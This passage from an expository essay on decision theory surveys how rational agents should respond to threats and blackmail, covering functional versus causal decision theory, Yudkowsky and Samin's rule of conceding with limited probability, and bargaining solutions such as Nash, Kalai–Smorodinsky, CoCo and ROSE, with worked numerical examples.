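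Gauthier writes mainly about the party that makes commitments and only remarks on the target. He suggests that the rational reply to a would-be threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might make no sense at all among fully rational people. He doesn't say when a target should keep to such a policy after it has failed to deter, but his test implies an answer. Suppose a target meets the blackmailer who errs with a probability of 0.0009 just once, and gets a letter by mistake. Without a policy of refusing, the target would have lost $1,000. If it keeps to the policy, it loses $1,000,000. By Gauthier's test it should pay, but by functional decision theory it should refuse. If the target faces a long series of such blackmailers, about one in 1,111 will send a letter by mistake. The policy then saves about $1,111,000 in payments for each $1,000,000 of harm, so refusing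 passes both tests. The disagreement is about the isolated case, where the target has no savings from other encounters to offset its loss.

### Can a rational agent keep such an intention?

MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories secures even the assurances. Gauthier tells agents to adopt whichever way of deliberating serves their aims best. While the neighbour is still deciding whether to help, a disposition to return her help serves the farmer best. Once she has helped, a disposition to break his word serves him better, so by Gauthier's own standard he should switch. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. The neighbour can foresee the switch, so the farmer's assurance was worthless from the beginning.

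MacIntosh proposes that if a threat is worth making, the threatener should change its preferences so that it would rather execute the threat than back down. In the running example, its payoff from executing would have to rise from −1 to something above 0. Executing would then be in its self-interest, and the threat would be credible by backward induction. Some consider it bad faith to revise one's aims for such a reason, but MacIntosh replies that this view leads to contradictions. The remedy works in theory, but it does so by turning the threatener into the unyielding type of the reputation models. It doesn't show that an agent whose aims stay the same has any reason to execute a failed threat.

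Functional decision theorists have their own answer to the reversion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their target, holding the letter, would not want to become a causal decision theorist for long enough to pay, because it reasons that an agent disposed to switch at that point would have been a tempting victim. The theory is therefore stable by its own standards. A causal decision theorist would endorse the switch because the letter has already arrived, so the appeal to stability won't persuade anyone who rejects the functional theorist's way of comparing options.

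Kroon disputes a different part of Kavka's argument. He agrees that retaliating would be irrational, but claims that a fully rational agent can form and keep the intention to retaliate while knowing this. He wants to defend the character of those who run a policy of deterrence, who Kavka's argument implies are deficient in reason or morals. A target is more concerned with whether the threatener would actually retaliate, and has some room to doubt it when the threatener intends to retaliate but believes that doing so would be irrational.

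### Does refusing win?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mostly by its results. Their agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem and escape the blackmailer, and they find it odd that a correct theory of rationality should leave its followers poorer. They admit that someone could always build a situation to punish a given theory, for instance by paying a million dollars to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. They therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which their theory does worse than a rival, but concede that they have no formal definition of fairness.

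Schwarz replies that whether refusing wins depends on the comparison. Among targets who have already received a letter, those who pay do far better. Over a whole life, a target known to refuse may do better because it gets fewer letters. He accepts that the lifetime comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build a successful agent. To test which choice is rational, he prefers to ask how an agent does across a wide range of problems, however it came to face them, and he expects selfish causal theorists to do better by that measure.

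In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer demands a dollar to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but imperfect predictor, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, and that what would have happened to another kind of person is irrelevant. A commenter on the post objected that a functional decision theorist does pay if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. That is right. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the target refuses to pay a dollar only when fewer than one in a million refusers would be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that a case with such a low error rate is still possible, and that the theory gets it wrong. He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

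A commenter on Schwarz's blog relayed a reply from a reader of the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that a predictor has to consider what you would do on receiving the letter before any letter exists, so you may be the imagined version of yourself in that prediction, and most likely are if you refuse. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer relies on your reputation or on how similar people have behaved, since such a prediction doesn't contain anyone who could wonder whether they are in it. The reader's argument is stronger if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of the target.

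Schwarz's other objection is that which disposition does better depends on the problems an agent will meet. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has filled the opaque box only for those who would take both boxes in the original. Everyone now takes both boxes. Those who would have taken one in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, and thinks nobody can say which disposition does better without knowing more about the world.

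By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition there is a difference, because the payout in Newcomb's Revenge depends on what the agent would do in another problem. But such situations can still arise. A company that hires couriers might turn away anyone who would fight a robber over the cash. A courier committed to refusing threats would then lose the job because of how they would behave in a different situation. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people constantly trust those whose character they judge to be reliable, which resembles Newcomb's problem, and that demons who punish reliability are rare. This is probably true of trust but less obviously true of threats, since many people have reasons to avoid or punish someone who will never back down.

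### What selection would reward

Evolution, markets and engineers tend to keep what works, but they may not settle the matter by favouring agents that follow one of the theories. They select for behaviour, and agents can behave the same way for quite different reasons.

Schwarz argues that evolution could have favoured people who refuse blackmail by changing what they care about. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather suffer the threatened harm than give in. In the running example, the target must dislike giving in by more than 6 units, the same figure as the forfeit in a contract that would bind it to refuse. A threatener leaves a target alone if it recognises that the target will refuse, whether out of pride or as a policy. Observers can't tell these two kinds of target apart by watching them refuse, and natural selection doesn't distinguish between them either. The players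 who learned to reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game might have been following a policy or might have disliked being cheated.

One of Schwarz's commenters objects that this confuses goals with strategies, because if we may adjust an agent's preferences until its choices turn out well, we have no standard left for judging decision theories. The objection is fair as philosophy, but selection favours agents whose choices turn out well, whether because of their goals or their strategies. In practice, though, a proud target and a functional decision theorist respond differently to a threatener who ignores the target's policy and would have made the threat anyway. The proud target refuses, as it refuses everyone, while the functional decision theorist gives in, since refusing would bring only the harm. Where such threateners and those who do respond to the target's policy are both common, and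 a target can tell them apart, selection could favour the functional decision theorist.

If a target can't tell which threateners will respond to its policy, its best choice depends on how common each kind is. Suppose some threateners stay away from anyone known to refuse, while the rest threaten anyway and carry out the threat if refused. A target that concedes loses 4 every time. One that refuses loses 10 each time it meets a threatener of the second kind, so refusing does better only if more than six in ten threateners stay away. Yudkowsky and Soares expect accurate prediction to become more common as artificial intelligence spreads, because programs are easier to copy and predict than brains. That would raise the share of threateners who can respond to a target's policy, but it wouldn't guarantee that they do.

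Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal decision theorist, given the chance, would rewrite itself to stop using causal decision theory in future problems, and they count this against the theory. The rewritten agent would still differ from a functional decision theorist. By causal reasoning, it gains nothing from changing how it responds to predictions that others have already made, so it would keep paying a blackmailer who studied it before the change but refuse one who studied it afterwards. Two causal decision theorists who rewrote themselves on different dates could therefore respond differently to the same blackmail letter.

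## Conceding with a probability that makes the threat unprofitable

A target can concede to some threats and still make threats unprofitable, as long as it refuses often enough that a threatener expects to lose by trying. Yudkowsky described such a policy in a novel he published online, where children learn it while dividing sweets. In 2024, Mikhail Samin extended it from bargaining to threats in general.

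### One time in five

In the running example, suppose the threatener has committed to carrying out its threat if the target refuses, and the target concedes with probability p. Making the threat then gains the threatener 4 units with probability p and loses it 1 unit with probability 1 − p. The threat is profitable only if 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above one fifth. At exactly one fifth, the threatener would be indifferent and might threaten out of spite, so the target should concede with a probability slightly below one fifth.

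If the threatener knows this policy and stays away, the target loses nothing, just as if it always refused. The two policies differ when a threatener makes the threat anyway, because it misjudged the target or never considered its policy. A target that concedes one time in five then loses 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 units on average, compared with 10 if it always refuses. This reduction is small, but conceding this often does not weaken deterrence as long as the threatener calculates correctly. The policy also does better than always conceding if more than about 55 per cent of threateners stay away, while always refusing requires more than 60 per cent.

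The limit on the probability of conceding depends only on what the threatener stands to gain and lose, not on the size of the harm to the target. If the threatener could make the target lose 1,000 units at the same loss to itself, the limit would still be one in five, and the target would lose about 801 units on average when threatened anyway.

This policy helps the target a great deal when carrying out the threat would cost the threatener a lot. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example demands $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 if the information comes out. A target could pay such a blackmailer 999 times in 1,000 and still make the blackmail unprofitable. If threatened anyway, it would lose about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for a target that always refuses. The policy doesn't help in Schwarz's case of the one-dollar demand if the blackmailer can reveal the secret at no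 cost. The limit on the probability of paying is then zero, so a target that wants to deter the blackmailer has to refuse every time.

### Splitting ten dollars

Suppose the fair division of $10 in the Ultimatum Game is $5 each. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts such offers with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under $5, which is less than it would have got by making the fair offer. For any offer below $5, the responder can make the offer unprofitable by accepting with a probability below 5 divided by the number of dollars the proposer would keep.

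Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests raising this fraction to the power 1.01, so that the proposer's expected gain falls slightly as the offer gets lower. He calculates that an offer of $4, accepted 83 per cent of the time, gives the proposer $4.98 and the responder $3.32 on average.

Two simpler policies also discourage low offers. One is to reject everything below $5. Yudkowsky objects that two people whose estimates of the fair share differ by a cent would then get nothing. The other is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so an offer of 40 per cent succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The proposer still does best by offering half, but even that fair offer fails half the time, so each player gets $2.50 on average. The responder could always accept fair offers, but would still reject lower ones much more often than deterrence requires. The policy also has no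 obvious equivalent for threats, which involve no sum to divide.

| Offer | Highest acceptance rate that deters | Responder's average gain | Proportional acceptance | Responder's average gain | Acceptance in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 40% | $1.60 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 30% | $0.90 | 45% |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 20% | $0.40 | 27% |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 10% | $0.10 | 20% |

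The last column comes from a study that Yudkowsky cites. People punished low offers more severely than his rule would. An offer of $3 earned proposers $3.15 on average, whereas an offer of $5, which 96 per cent of responders accepted, earned them $4.80. Subjects who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were more lenient towards $4 offers, accepting about 92 per cent of them. Proposers could exploit this, since offering those subjects $4 earned them $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for offering $5.

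Yudkowsky thinks the extra severity may be sensible when proposers can't tell responders apart. Suppose most responders accept $3 70 per cent of the time, which makes the offer worth $4.90 to the proposer, but a few accept it 90 per cent of the time, which makes it worth $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is lenient, offering $3 pays better on average than offering $5. The stricter responders then receive low offers too, although their policy alone would have deterred those offers.

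A proposer can use the same rule against a stubborn responder. If the responder accepts nothing below $9, the proposer can offer $9 with a probability just under 5/9 and a small amount otherwise. The responder then averages less than the $5 it could have had by accepting a fair offer.

### Why one gives way so often in Chicken

Samin applied the rule to a game of Chicken with an unusually bad crash. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair outcome.

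Now suppose one driver commits to keep going. If the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than the 2 expected from the coin toss as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, the committed driver gets 1.85 on average and the other driver gets −3.97. Always swerving would get the other driver −1 but reward the commitment, and never swerving would get the other driver −100.

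All three cases follow from one formula. Let p be the probability that the target concedes, G what the threatener gets if the target concedes, C what the threatener loses if it carries out the threat, and F what it would get by behaving fairly. The threat is unprofitable if pG − (1 − p)C is less than F, or equivalently if p is below (F + C)/(G + C).

| Case | F | G | C | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
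| Demand for 4 units | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1/5, or 20% |
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | 102/105, or 97% |

The limit is high when the threatener risks a lot to gain a little. In Chicken, it risks 102 units, counting the fair outcome it gives up, to gain 3 more than that outcome. If the committed driver lost only 1 unit in a crash, the limit would fall to one half. The limit is also high for the greedy proposer, who risks only the fair deal, worth $5, to gain $1 more. In the running example, the threatener risks 1 unit to gain 4, so the target has to refuse most of the time. A target that follows the rule therefore avoids most of the harm in Chicken, but in the running example it suffers the harm four times in five if its policy fails to deter the threat.

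### When the target doesn't know the payoffs

To use the formula, the target needs to know what the threatener would gain and lose. Suppose the target believes the threatener would lose 1 unit by executing the threat, and so concedes 19 per cent of the time. If the threatener would actually lose only half a unit, the correct limit is one ninth, and the threatener gains about 0.36 units on average from each threat.

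According to Samin, a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should never concede. If it knows a little, it should concede with a probability low enough to be sure the threat is unprofitable. So a target that knows only that the cost is between half a unit and 2 units should keep this probability below one ninth. This is safe, but it removes much of the advantage over always refusing, because the target loses 9.3 units on average if it is threatened anyway.

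The rule also changes what a threatener wants others to believe. In the classical account, a threatener gains by appearing not to mind carrying out its threat. But a target that follows the rule concedes more often when carrying out the threat looks more harmful to the threatener. A threatener that has already shown it is bound to carry out its threat would therefore like to exaggerate this harm, so the target can't simply believe its claims about it.

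### When a second offer follows the first

The rule assumes that a rejection is final. If the proposer can improve its offer and the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can exploit the responder.

Suppose the proposer offers $1, then $2 if the responder rejects that, and so on up to $5. The responder applies the usual limits, accepting the first offer five times in nine, the second five times in eight, and so on. They always reach a deal, and the proposer averages about $8.33 of the $10. In the running example, the threatener can likewise demand 4 units, then 3, then 2, then 1, before it carries out the threat. Under the target's limits, each demand would at best break even on its own, but together they gain the threatener about 1.8 units.

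The responder can't stop this just by rejecting every later offer that is still unfair. The proposer can offer $1 and then, if the responder rejects it, offer $5. The proposer gets $9 five times in nine and $5 otherwise, an average of about $7.22.

The responder can keep low offers unprofitable by accounting for the possible later offer when it sets the probability of accepting the first. Suppose the proposer offers $4 and has an even chance of offering $5 after a rejection. If the responder accepts the $4 with probability p, the proposer expects 6p + 2.5(1 − p). This is less than the $5 it would get by making a fair offer first only if p is below 71 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when a rejection is final. With a 90 per cent chance of a fair second offer, the limit drops to 33 per cent. If a fair second offer is certain, the responder must always reject the first.

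Samin suggests ways to avoid estimating these chances. A responder facing someone who tends to improve rejected offers can reject the first offer outright, explain its policy, and warn that the next rejection will be final. It can also haggle until the other side won't improve its offer any further, then leave the decision to chance.

One of Samin's readers objected that people sometimes have honest reasons for making a better second offer. A buyer whose offer was rejected may try elsewhere, find that the alternatives are worse than expected, and come back willing to pay more. A seller who treats every rejection as final would lose that sale, but reopening talks invites buyers to pretend that something has changed. The reader didn't know of a policy that allowed for new information and still couldn't be exploited, and the discussion didn't produce one.

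A proposer can also benefit from keeping a responder unsure whether an offer is final. *Possibly-Final Offers* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a seller who doesn't know the highest price a buyer would pay. If the buyer is risk-averse, the seller may do best to make an offer that is final with some probability and otherwise to follow a rejection with a better one. As the buyer's risk aversion grows without limit, the seller's expected profit approaches what it would make if it knew the buyer's highest price.

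### Making the randomness believable

A policy of conceding one time in five deters only if threateners believe that the target will refuse the other four times. They have reason to doubt it, because a target whose die roll requires it to refuse will be tempted to roll again if the threatener is bound to carry out the threat. A functional or updateless decision theorist abides by the roll for the same reason it would refuse the blackmailer. A causal or evidential decision theorist would have to bind itself in advance, perhaps by handing the decision to someone else or to a machine.

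In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a risk analyst at a financial technology company describes trying the idea on an employer. Before the annual performance review, the analyst told the boss how likely they were to stay after each possible rating: 100 per cent after the top rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a poor one, and 50 per cent after being put on an improvement plan. The analyst was rated average, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The analyst doesn't estimate what the company gained from giving a lower rating, so it isn't clear whether these probabilities made a lower rating unprofitable. One reader warned that such a scheme would damage trust in most workplaces.

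The boss didn't see the die. The analyst had offered to publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the number that would start a random number generator, but the company thought this unnecessary. The hash would have let the boss check afterwards that the number hadn't changed, but the analyst could still have chosen a number that gave a particular result. To rule that out, the boss could have supplied a second number after receiving the hash, with both numbers then fed into the generator.

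A target that has faced many threats can point to its record instead. If it has conceded to only two of ten similar demands, threateners have fairly good evidence that it concedes less than half the time, because a target that conceded half the time would concede to two or fewer out of ten only about 5 per cent of the time. But one or two cases provide very little evidence.

The threatener must also be unable to predict the roll. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer predicts the target's behaviour perfectly. If its predictions include the roll, it sends a letter only when the target is going to pay. A target that pays 999 times in 1,000 will then receive a letter 999 times in 1,000, and pay $1,000 each time. Only a policy of never paying deters such a blackmailer. But the target doesn't need true randomness, as long as the threatener can't work out the decision in advance.

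Accepting low offers with a published probability is useful when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. A responder with a fixed threshold of $5 would turn down every offer from a proposer who sincerely believes that $4.80 is fair. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* doubted that the randomness was worthwhile, correctly noting that a fixed threshold gives a calculating proposer the same reason to make a fair offer, while a published probability may tempt an optimistic one to gamble on a low offer. A responder who meets only people who share its view of what is fair gains nothing from randomizing.

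### A rule without a derivation

A target that has already decided which outcome is fair can use the formula to calculate how often it can concede while keeping threats unprofitable. The formula doesn't show that a rational target must choose this policy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system.

The policy that can so far be derived from a policy-based theory is greedier than the rule. Yudkowsky describes a responder that looks for a policy it can prove will bring it $10, and failing that, $9. If the proposer is a causal decision theorist who can predict the responder, the responder settles on "reject anything below $9", and the proposer offers $9. The responder stops at $5 only because Yudkowsky adds a notion of fairness to the theory, and a threatener could reason in the same way about its own policy. When a reader asked Samin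 whether he could formalise the theory and derive the rule from it, he didn't supply a derivation, but said he would be moderately surprised if functional or updateless decision theory preferred a different policy.

The idea started as an informal principle of negotiation. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose two players would each get 12 by cooperating fully and 8 if they fail to agree, and one insists on a split of 13 to 11 in its own favour. The other should refuse that split but could accept 11 for the first player and 10 for itself. Both then get more than 8, but the first player still gets less than 12.

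Yudkowsky noted that his principle rules out giving in to blackmail, since a blackmailer who gets paid ends up better off than if it had never made the threat. A commenter suggested that the player who considers the 13 to 11 split unfair could accept it with a probability of 80 per cent, which would give the other player 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 on average. Another reader replied that the other player would then lose nothing by making the demand, so the probability has to be slightly lower. If the principle applies to average payoffs, it allows a target to give in to threats sometimes. In the running example, a target that concedes slightly less than one time in five leaves the threatener with an average payoff just below the baseline.

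*Cooperative Oracles*, a later series of posts, proves part of the principle. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, it must have a response that keeps the outcome in that set, and these responses must not jump abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Some outcome is then acceptable to every player, and the players can choose one where switching to another acceptable outcome couldn't make one player better off without making another worse off. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other only 0.8. Each also insists that the other's share shrink a little whenever its own falls short. They end up with about 0.77 each.

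The proof takes as given each player's view of what counts as exploitation. It also covers a player who considers it fair to cooperate no matter what the other does, so it gives nobody a reason to resist exploitation.

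## Bargaining solutions and disagreement about what is fair

The probabilistic rule sets how often a target concedes once it has decided which outcome is fair, but not how it should decide. Economists have proposed several methods for deciding, called bargaining solutions, which pick one outcome based on the outcomes two parties could agree on and what each party gets if they fail to agree. The best-known solutions often pick different outcomes, and most favour a party that can make failure to agree worse for the other.

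### How a threat moves the disagreement point

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Without a threat, it is the same as the baseline, so in the running example both parties get 0 and have nothing to bargain over. Now suppose the threatener commits to executing its threat unless the two reach a deal, and they can settle on any payment, not just 4 units. The disagreement point moves to −10 for the target and −1 for the threatener, so a deal saves them 11 units in total. If they split this equally, each ends up 5.5 units above the disagreement point, so the target pays 4.5.

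The payment is half the difference between the harm to the target and the loss to the threatener. If the harm were 1,000 units instead of 10, the target would pay 499.5. A target that always shares the saving equally therefore gives threateners a reason to look for worse harms. Under the probabilistic rule, a larger harm wouldn't make the target concede more often.

### Two ways to divide ten units

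The mathematician John Nash published the most widely used solution in 1950. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and showed that only one solution meets them all. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gives the four conditions:

- Efficiency: no other outcome would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' labels makes no difference.
- Invariance: the units in which each party's payoffs are measured make no difference.
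- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the solution would not have picked makes no difference.

Let v1 and v2 be the parties' payoffs from an agreement, and d1 and d2 their payoffs at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises (v1 − d1)(v2 − d2), the product of the two gains.

To see why, we can choose units in which each party gains 1 from the agreement with the largest product. If the parties can also agree to lotteries, no available agreement gives them a total gain of more than 2, because mixing in a small chance of such an agreement would raise the product. If every division of 2 units were available, symmetry and efficiency would pick a gain of 1 each. By the last condition, removing the divisions that aren't available doesn't change that choice.

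Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected that last condition in 1975. Let b1 and b2 be the highest payoffs the two parties could each get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so that (v1 − d1)/(b1 − d1) = (v2 − d2)/(b2 − d2).

Suppose two players can agree on any payoffs that sum to at most 10, but player 2 can get at most 6. Each gets 0 if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 5, so that is the Nash solution. The limit on player 2 doesn't change this solution, because it only rules out outcomes with a smaller product. The limit does change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Those maximums are 10 for player 1 and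 6 for player 2, so each player gets 62.5 per cent of their maximum, which is 6.25 for player 1 and 3.75 for player 2.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. If player 2 can now get at least as much as before for every payoff player 1 might receive, and player 1's best possible payoff hasn't changed, then player 2 must not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose a new agreement becomes available that gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and player 2 a payoff of 4, and the players can toss coins between agreements. Player 2's options have only improved, but its Nash payoff falls from 5 to 4.33, while its Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff rises from 3.75 to 4.11.

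The solutions also differ when one party dislikes risk more than the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers a pie shared between a risk-neutral party and one whose payoff is the square root of its share. The risk-averse party gets a third of the pie under Nash and 38 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

One argument for the Nash solution is that it can emerge from haggling. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing a split, and each rejection shrinks the amount to be split. As the parties become more patient, the split they agree on approaches the Nash solution. But this result depends on the procedure. Rasmusen points out that there are infinitely many equilibria if the parties instead name their demands simultaneously and get nothing when the demands are incompatible. In the example above, demands of 5 and 5 are one equilibrium, and demands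 of 6.25 and 3.75 are another.

Rasmusen offers another model with only one equilibrium. Each party chooses how tough to be, and toughness brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which pushes identical parties towards an equal split. In his first example, however, they fail to agree half the time, so the equilibrium is wasteful even though it is unique and the split is equal.

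### Choosing the threat first

Nash returned to the subject in 1953 with a game in which each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if bargaining fails. The two threats, t1 and t2, determine the disagreement point, and the parties then settle on the agreement that maximises (v1 − d1(t1, t2))(v2 − d2(t1, t2)). Each party chooses its threat anticipating how it will affect that agreement.

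If the parties can pay each other and their payoffs can sum to at most M, the agreement gives player 1 a payoff of (M + d1 − d2)/2. Player 1 therefore chooses the threat that makes d1 − d2 as large as possible, and player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. A threat is worth choosing if it would hurt the other party more than the party making it. In the running example the harm is 10 and the cost is 1, so the threatener chooses the threat and receives 4.5. (The condition applies because the payment is open to negotiation. With a fixed demand, a threat can succeed even if it would hurt the threatener more.)

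The parties always reach an agreement in this game, so they never carry out their threats. The threats still affect the agreement, but only because Nash assumes that the parties can't go back on them. If a threatener could reconsider after bargaining failed, it would do nothing, and the disagreement point would return to 0 for both parties.

The CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value applies the same formula to any game in which two players can pay each other. Player 1 gets half of the largest total the two could achieve together, plus half of what player 1 would score in a contest where each tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. In the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that this encourages everyone to invent ways of hurting others. If one player could, at no cost to themselves, inflict a harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, they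 can demand $500 for not doing so.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the conditions behind the CoCo value, that having more options should never make a party worse off. One might reject this condition because of cases like Chicken. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could expect the driver to swerve sometimes, so the extra option could leave the driver worse off. Diffractor would pay someone who had no way to avoid causing harm, but sees no reason to pay someone who could simply choose not to cause it.

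One remedy is to require each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's, so that both would want to follow their fallbacks if talks failed. In the running example, the threatener would not carry out the threat, so the target pays nothing. But many games have several such pairs of fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. A reader also objected that a functional or updateless decision theorist chooses its whole policy for its results, so it may have good reason to adopt a harsh fallback that it would not otherwise want to carry out.

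### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, keeps the structure of the CoCo value but replaces the contest. Suppose player 1 moves first. It chooses an action, then pays player 2 just enough to respond in the way that gives the two the largest total. The most player 1 can make from this is

For each action player 1 could take, we subtract the most that player 2 could get for itself from the largest total that player 2's response can produce. S1 is the largest of these differences.

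S2 is the same quantity with the roles reversed. The ROSE value gives player 1 (M + S1 − S2)/2, the average of its payoffs from moving first and moving second.

A harm that player 2 suffers whatever player 2 does lowers both terms inside the brackets by the same amount, so it can't raise S1. It lowers S1 if inflicting it reduces player 1's payoff. In the running example, a threatener that can only choose whether to inflict the harm gets nothing. If it gained half a unit from inflicting the harm, the target would pay it half a unit to refrain. The CoCo value would give this threatener 5.25 units.

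In the simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is then the only solution that meets five conditions: nobody gets less than they could secure alone, no possible gain is wasted, adding duplicate options doesn't change the result, the party that acts never loses by having more options, and adding ways to destroy payoffs at no loss to the destroyer doesn't change the result. When both parties can act, the ROSE value still meets the last condition, but Diffractor is less satisfied with the conditions needed to prove that it is the only solution.

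Diffractor calls the ROSE value threat-resistant rather than threat-immune because a threatener can still gain from conditional threats. Suppose both parties can commit, and the harm falls only on a target that refuses to hand over 4 units. If the threatener moves first, it commits to the threat and gets 4 units, but if the target moves first, it commits to refusing and the threatener gets nothing. The ROSE value averages these two classical answers, so the threatener gets 2 units. Raising the harm from 10 units to 1,000 doesn't change this amount, but doubling the demand to 8 would double it. The averaging doesn't explain why either party should accept the result when it expects to move first.

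For bargaining problems such as dividing 10 units, the ROSE value can also be worked out without money. If player 1 could choose any agreement that leaves player 2 no worse off than if bargaining failed, it would take all 10 units. Given the same choice, player 2 would take 6 and leave player 1 with 4. The ROSE solution is the average of these two agreements, which gives 7 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. The next table also shows what happens if someone makes player 2 lose five units when bargaining fails, assuming that no agreement can give either player less than 0.

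| Solution | Failure gives both 0 | Failure costs player 2 five units |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 and 5 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.25 and 3.75 | 7.14 and 2.86 |
| ROSE | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |

Player 2 does worse under ROSE than under the other solutions compared when there is no threat, and better when there is one. The disagreement point affects the ROSE outcome only when it limits how much one party can ask for before the other would rather walk away.

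Without money to put payoffs on a common scale, a game can have several ROSE solutions, and the parties may prefer different ones. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which to use, and expects each round to narrow the disagreement, but has not proved this. A reader pointed out that one obstinate party could still jeopardize the whole agreement over whatever disagreement remained. Diffractor also has no argument that rational agents would arrive at the ROSE value from more basic principles.

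### Claims that sum to 11.25

Suppose player 1 thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair and player 2 thinks the Nash solution is. Player 1 claims 6.25 of the 10 units and player 2 claims 5, for a total of 11.25. If neither gives way, both get nothing. Both know all the payoffs, and each can defend its claim with a principle that treats the parties alike. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two solutions to explain how cooperation can fail even when everyone's payoffs are transparent.

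If player 2 applies the probabilistic rule to the demand for 6.25, it accepts slightly less than 80 per cent of the time (5 divided by 6.25), so about one bargain in five fails. Player 1 averages just under 5, and player 2 just under 3. If player 2 makes the demand and player 1 applies the rule, about one bargain in four fails, because player 1 thinks that player 2 deserves 3.75, not 5. The rule treats a demanding player the same whether they sincerely believe in the other solution or adopted it because it gives them more.

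### Learning agents with different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using computer programs that learn by trial and error. It uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents use different principles to choose among outcomes that would benefit everyone.

In the simplest game, two players each choose between two options. They get 4 and 1 if both choose the first, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. A reasonable principle supports each of three outcomes. Both choosing the first option gives the highest total, both choosing the second is best for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin to decide which option they both choose maximises the product of their expected payoffs.

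A more complex game takes place on a grid. The players can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. Always collecting coins together gives the highest total payoff, but a principle that penalises inequality allows the player who benefits less to sometimes collect its own coins.

The researchers trained agents with a version of tit-for-tat. Each agent learned to cooperate according to a given principle and to punish a partner that seemed to defect. They then paired agents that had trained separately. On their scale, 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two principles. The table below shows the average scores in the grid game, with one player's principle in the rows and the other's in the columns.

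| | Highest total | Less inequality | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different principles scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because they clash only when the player who benefits less objects to inequality. That player then takes coins for itself, and its partner punishes it for defecting. If the player who benefits less cares only about the total, it has no reason to take those coins. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served a different impartial principle. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which learning agents that value equality penalise partners who cooperate fully but earn more because of their role.

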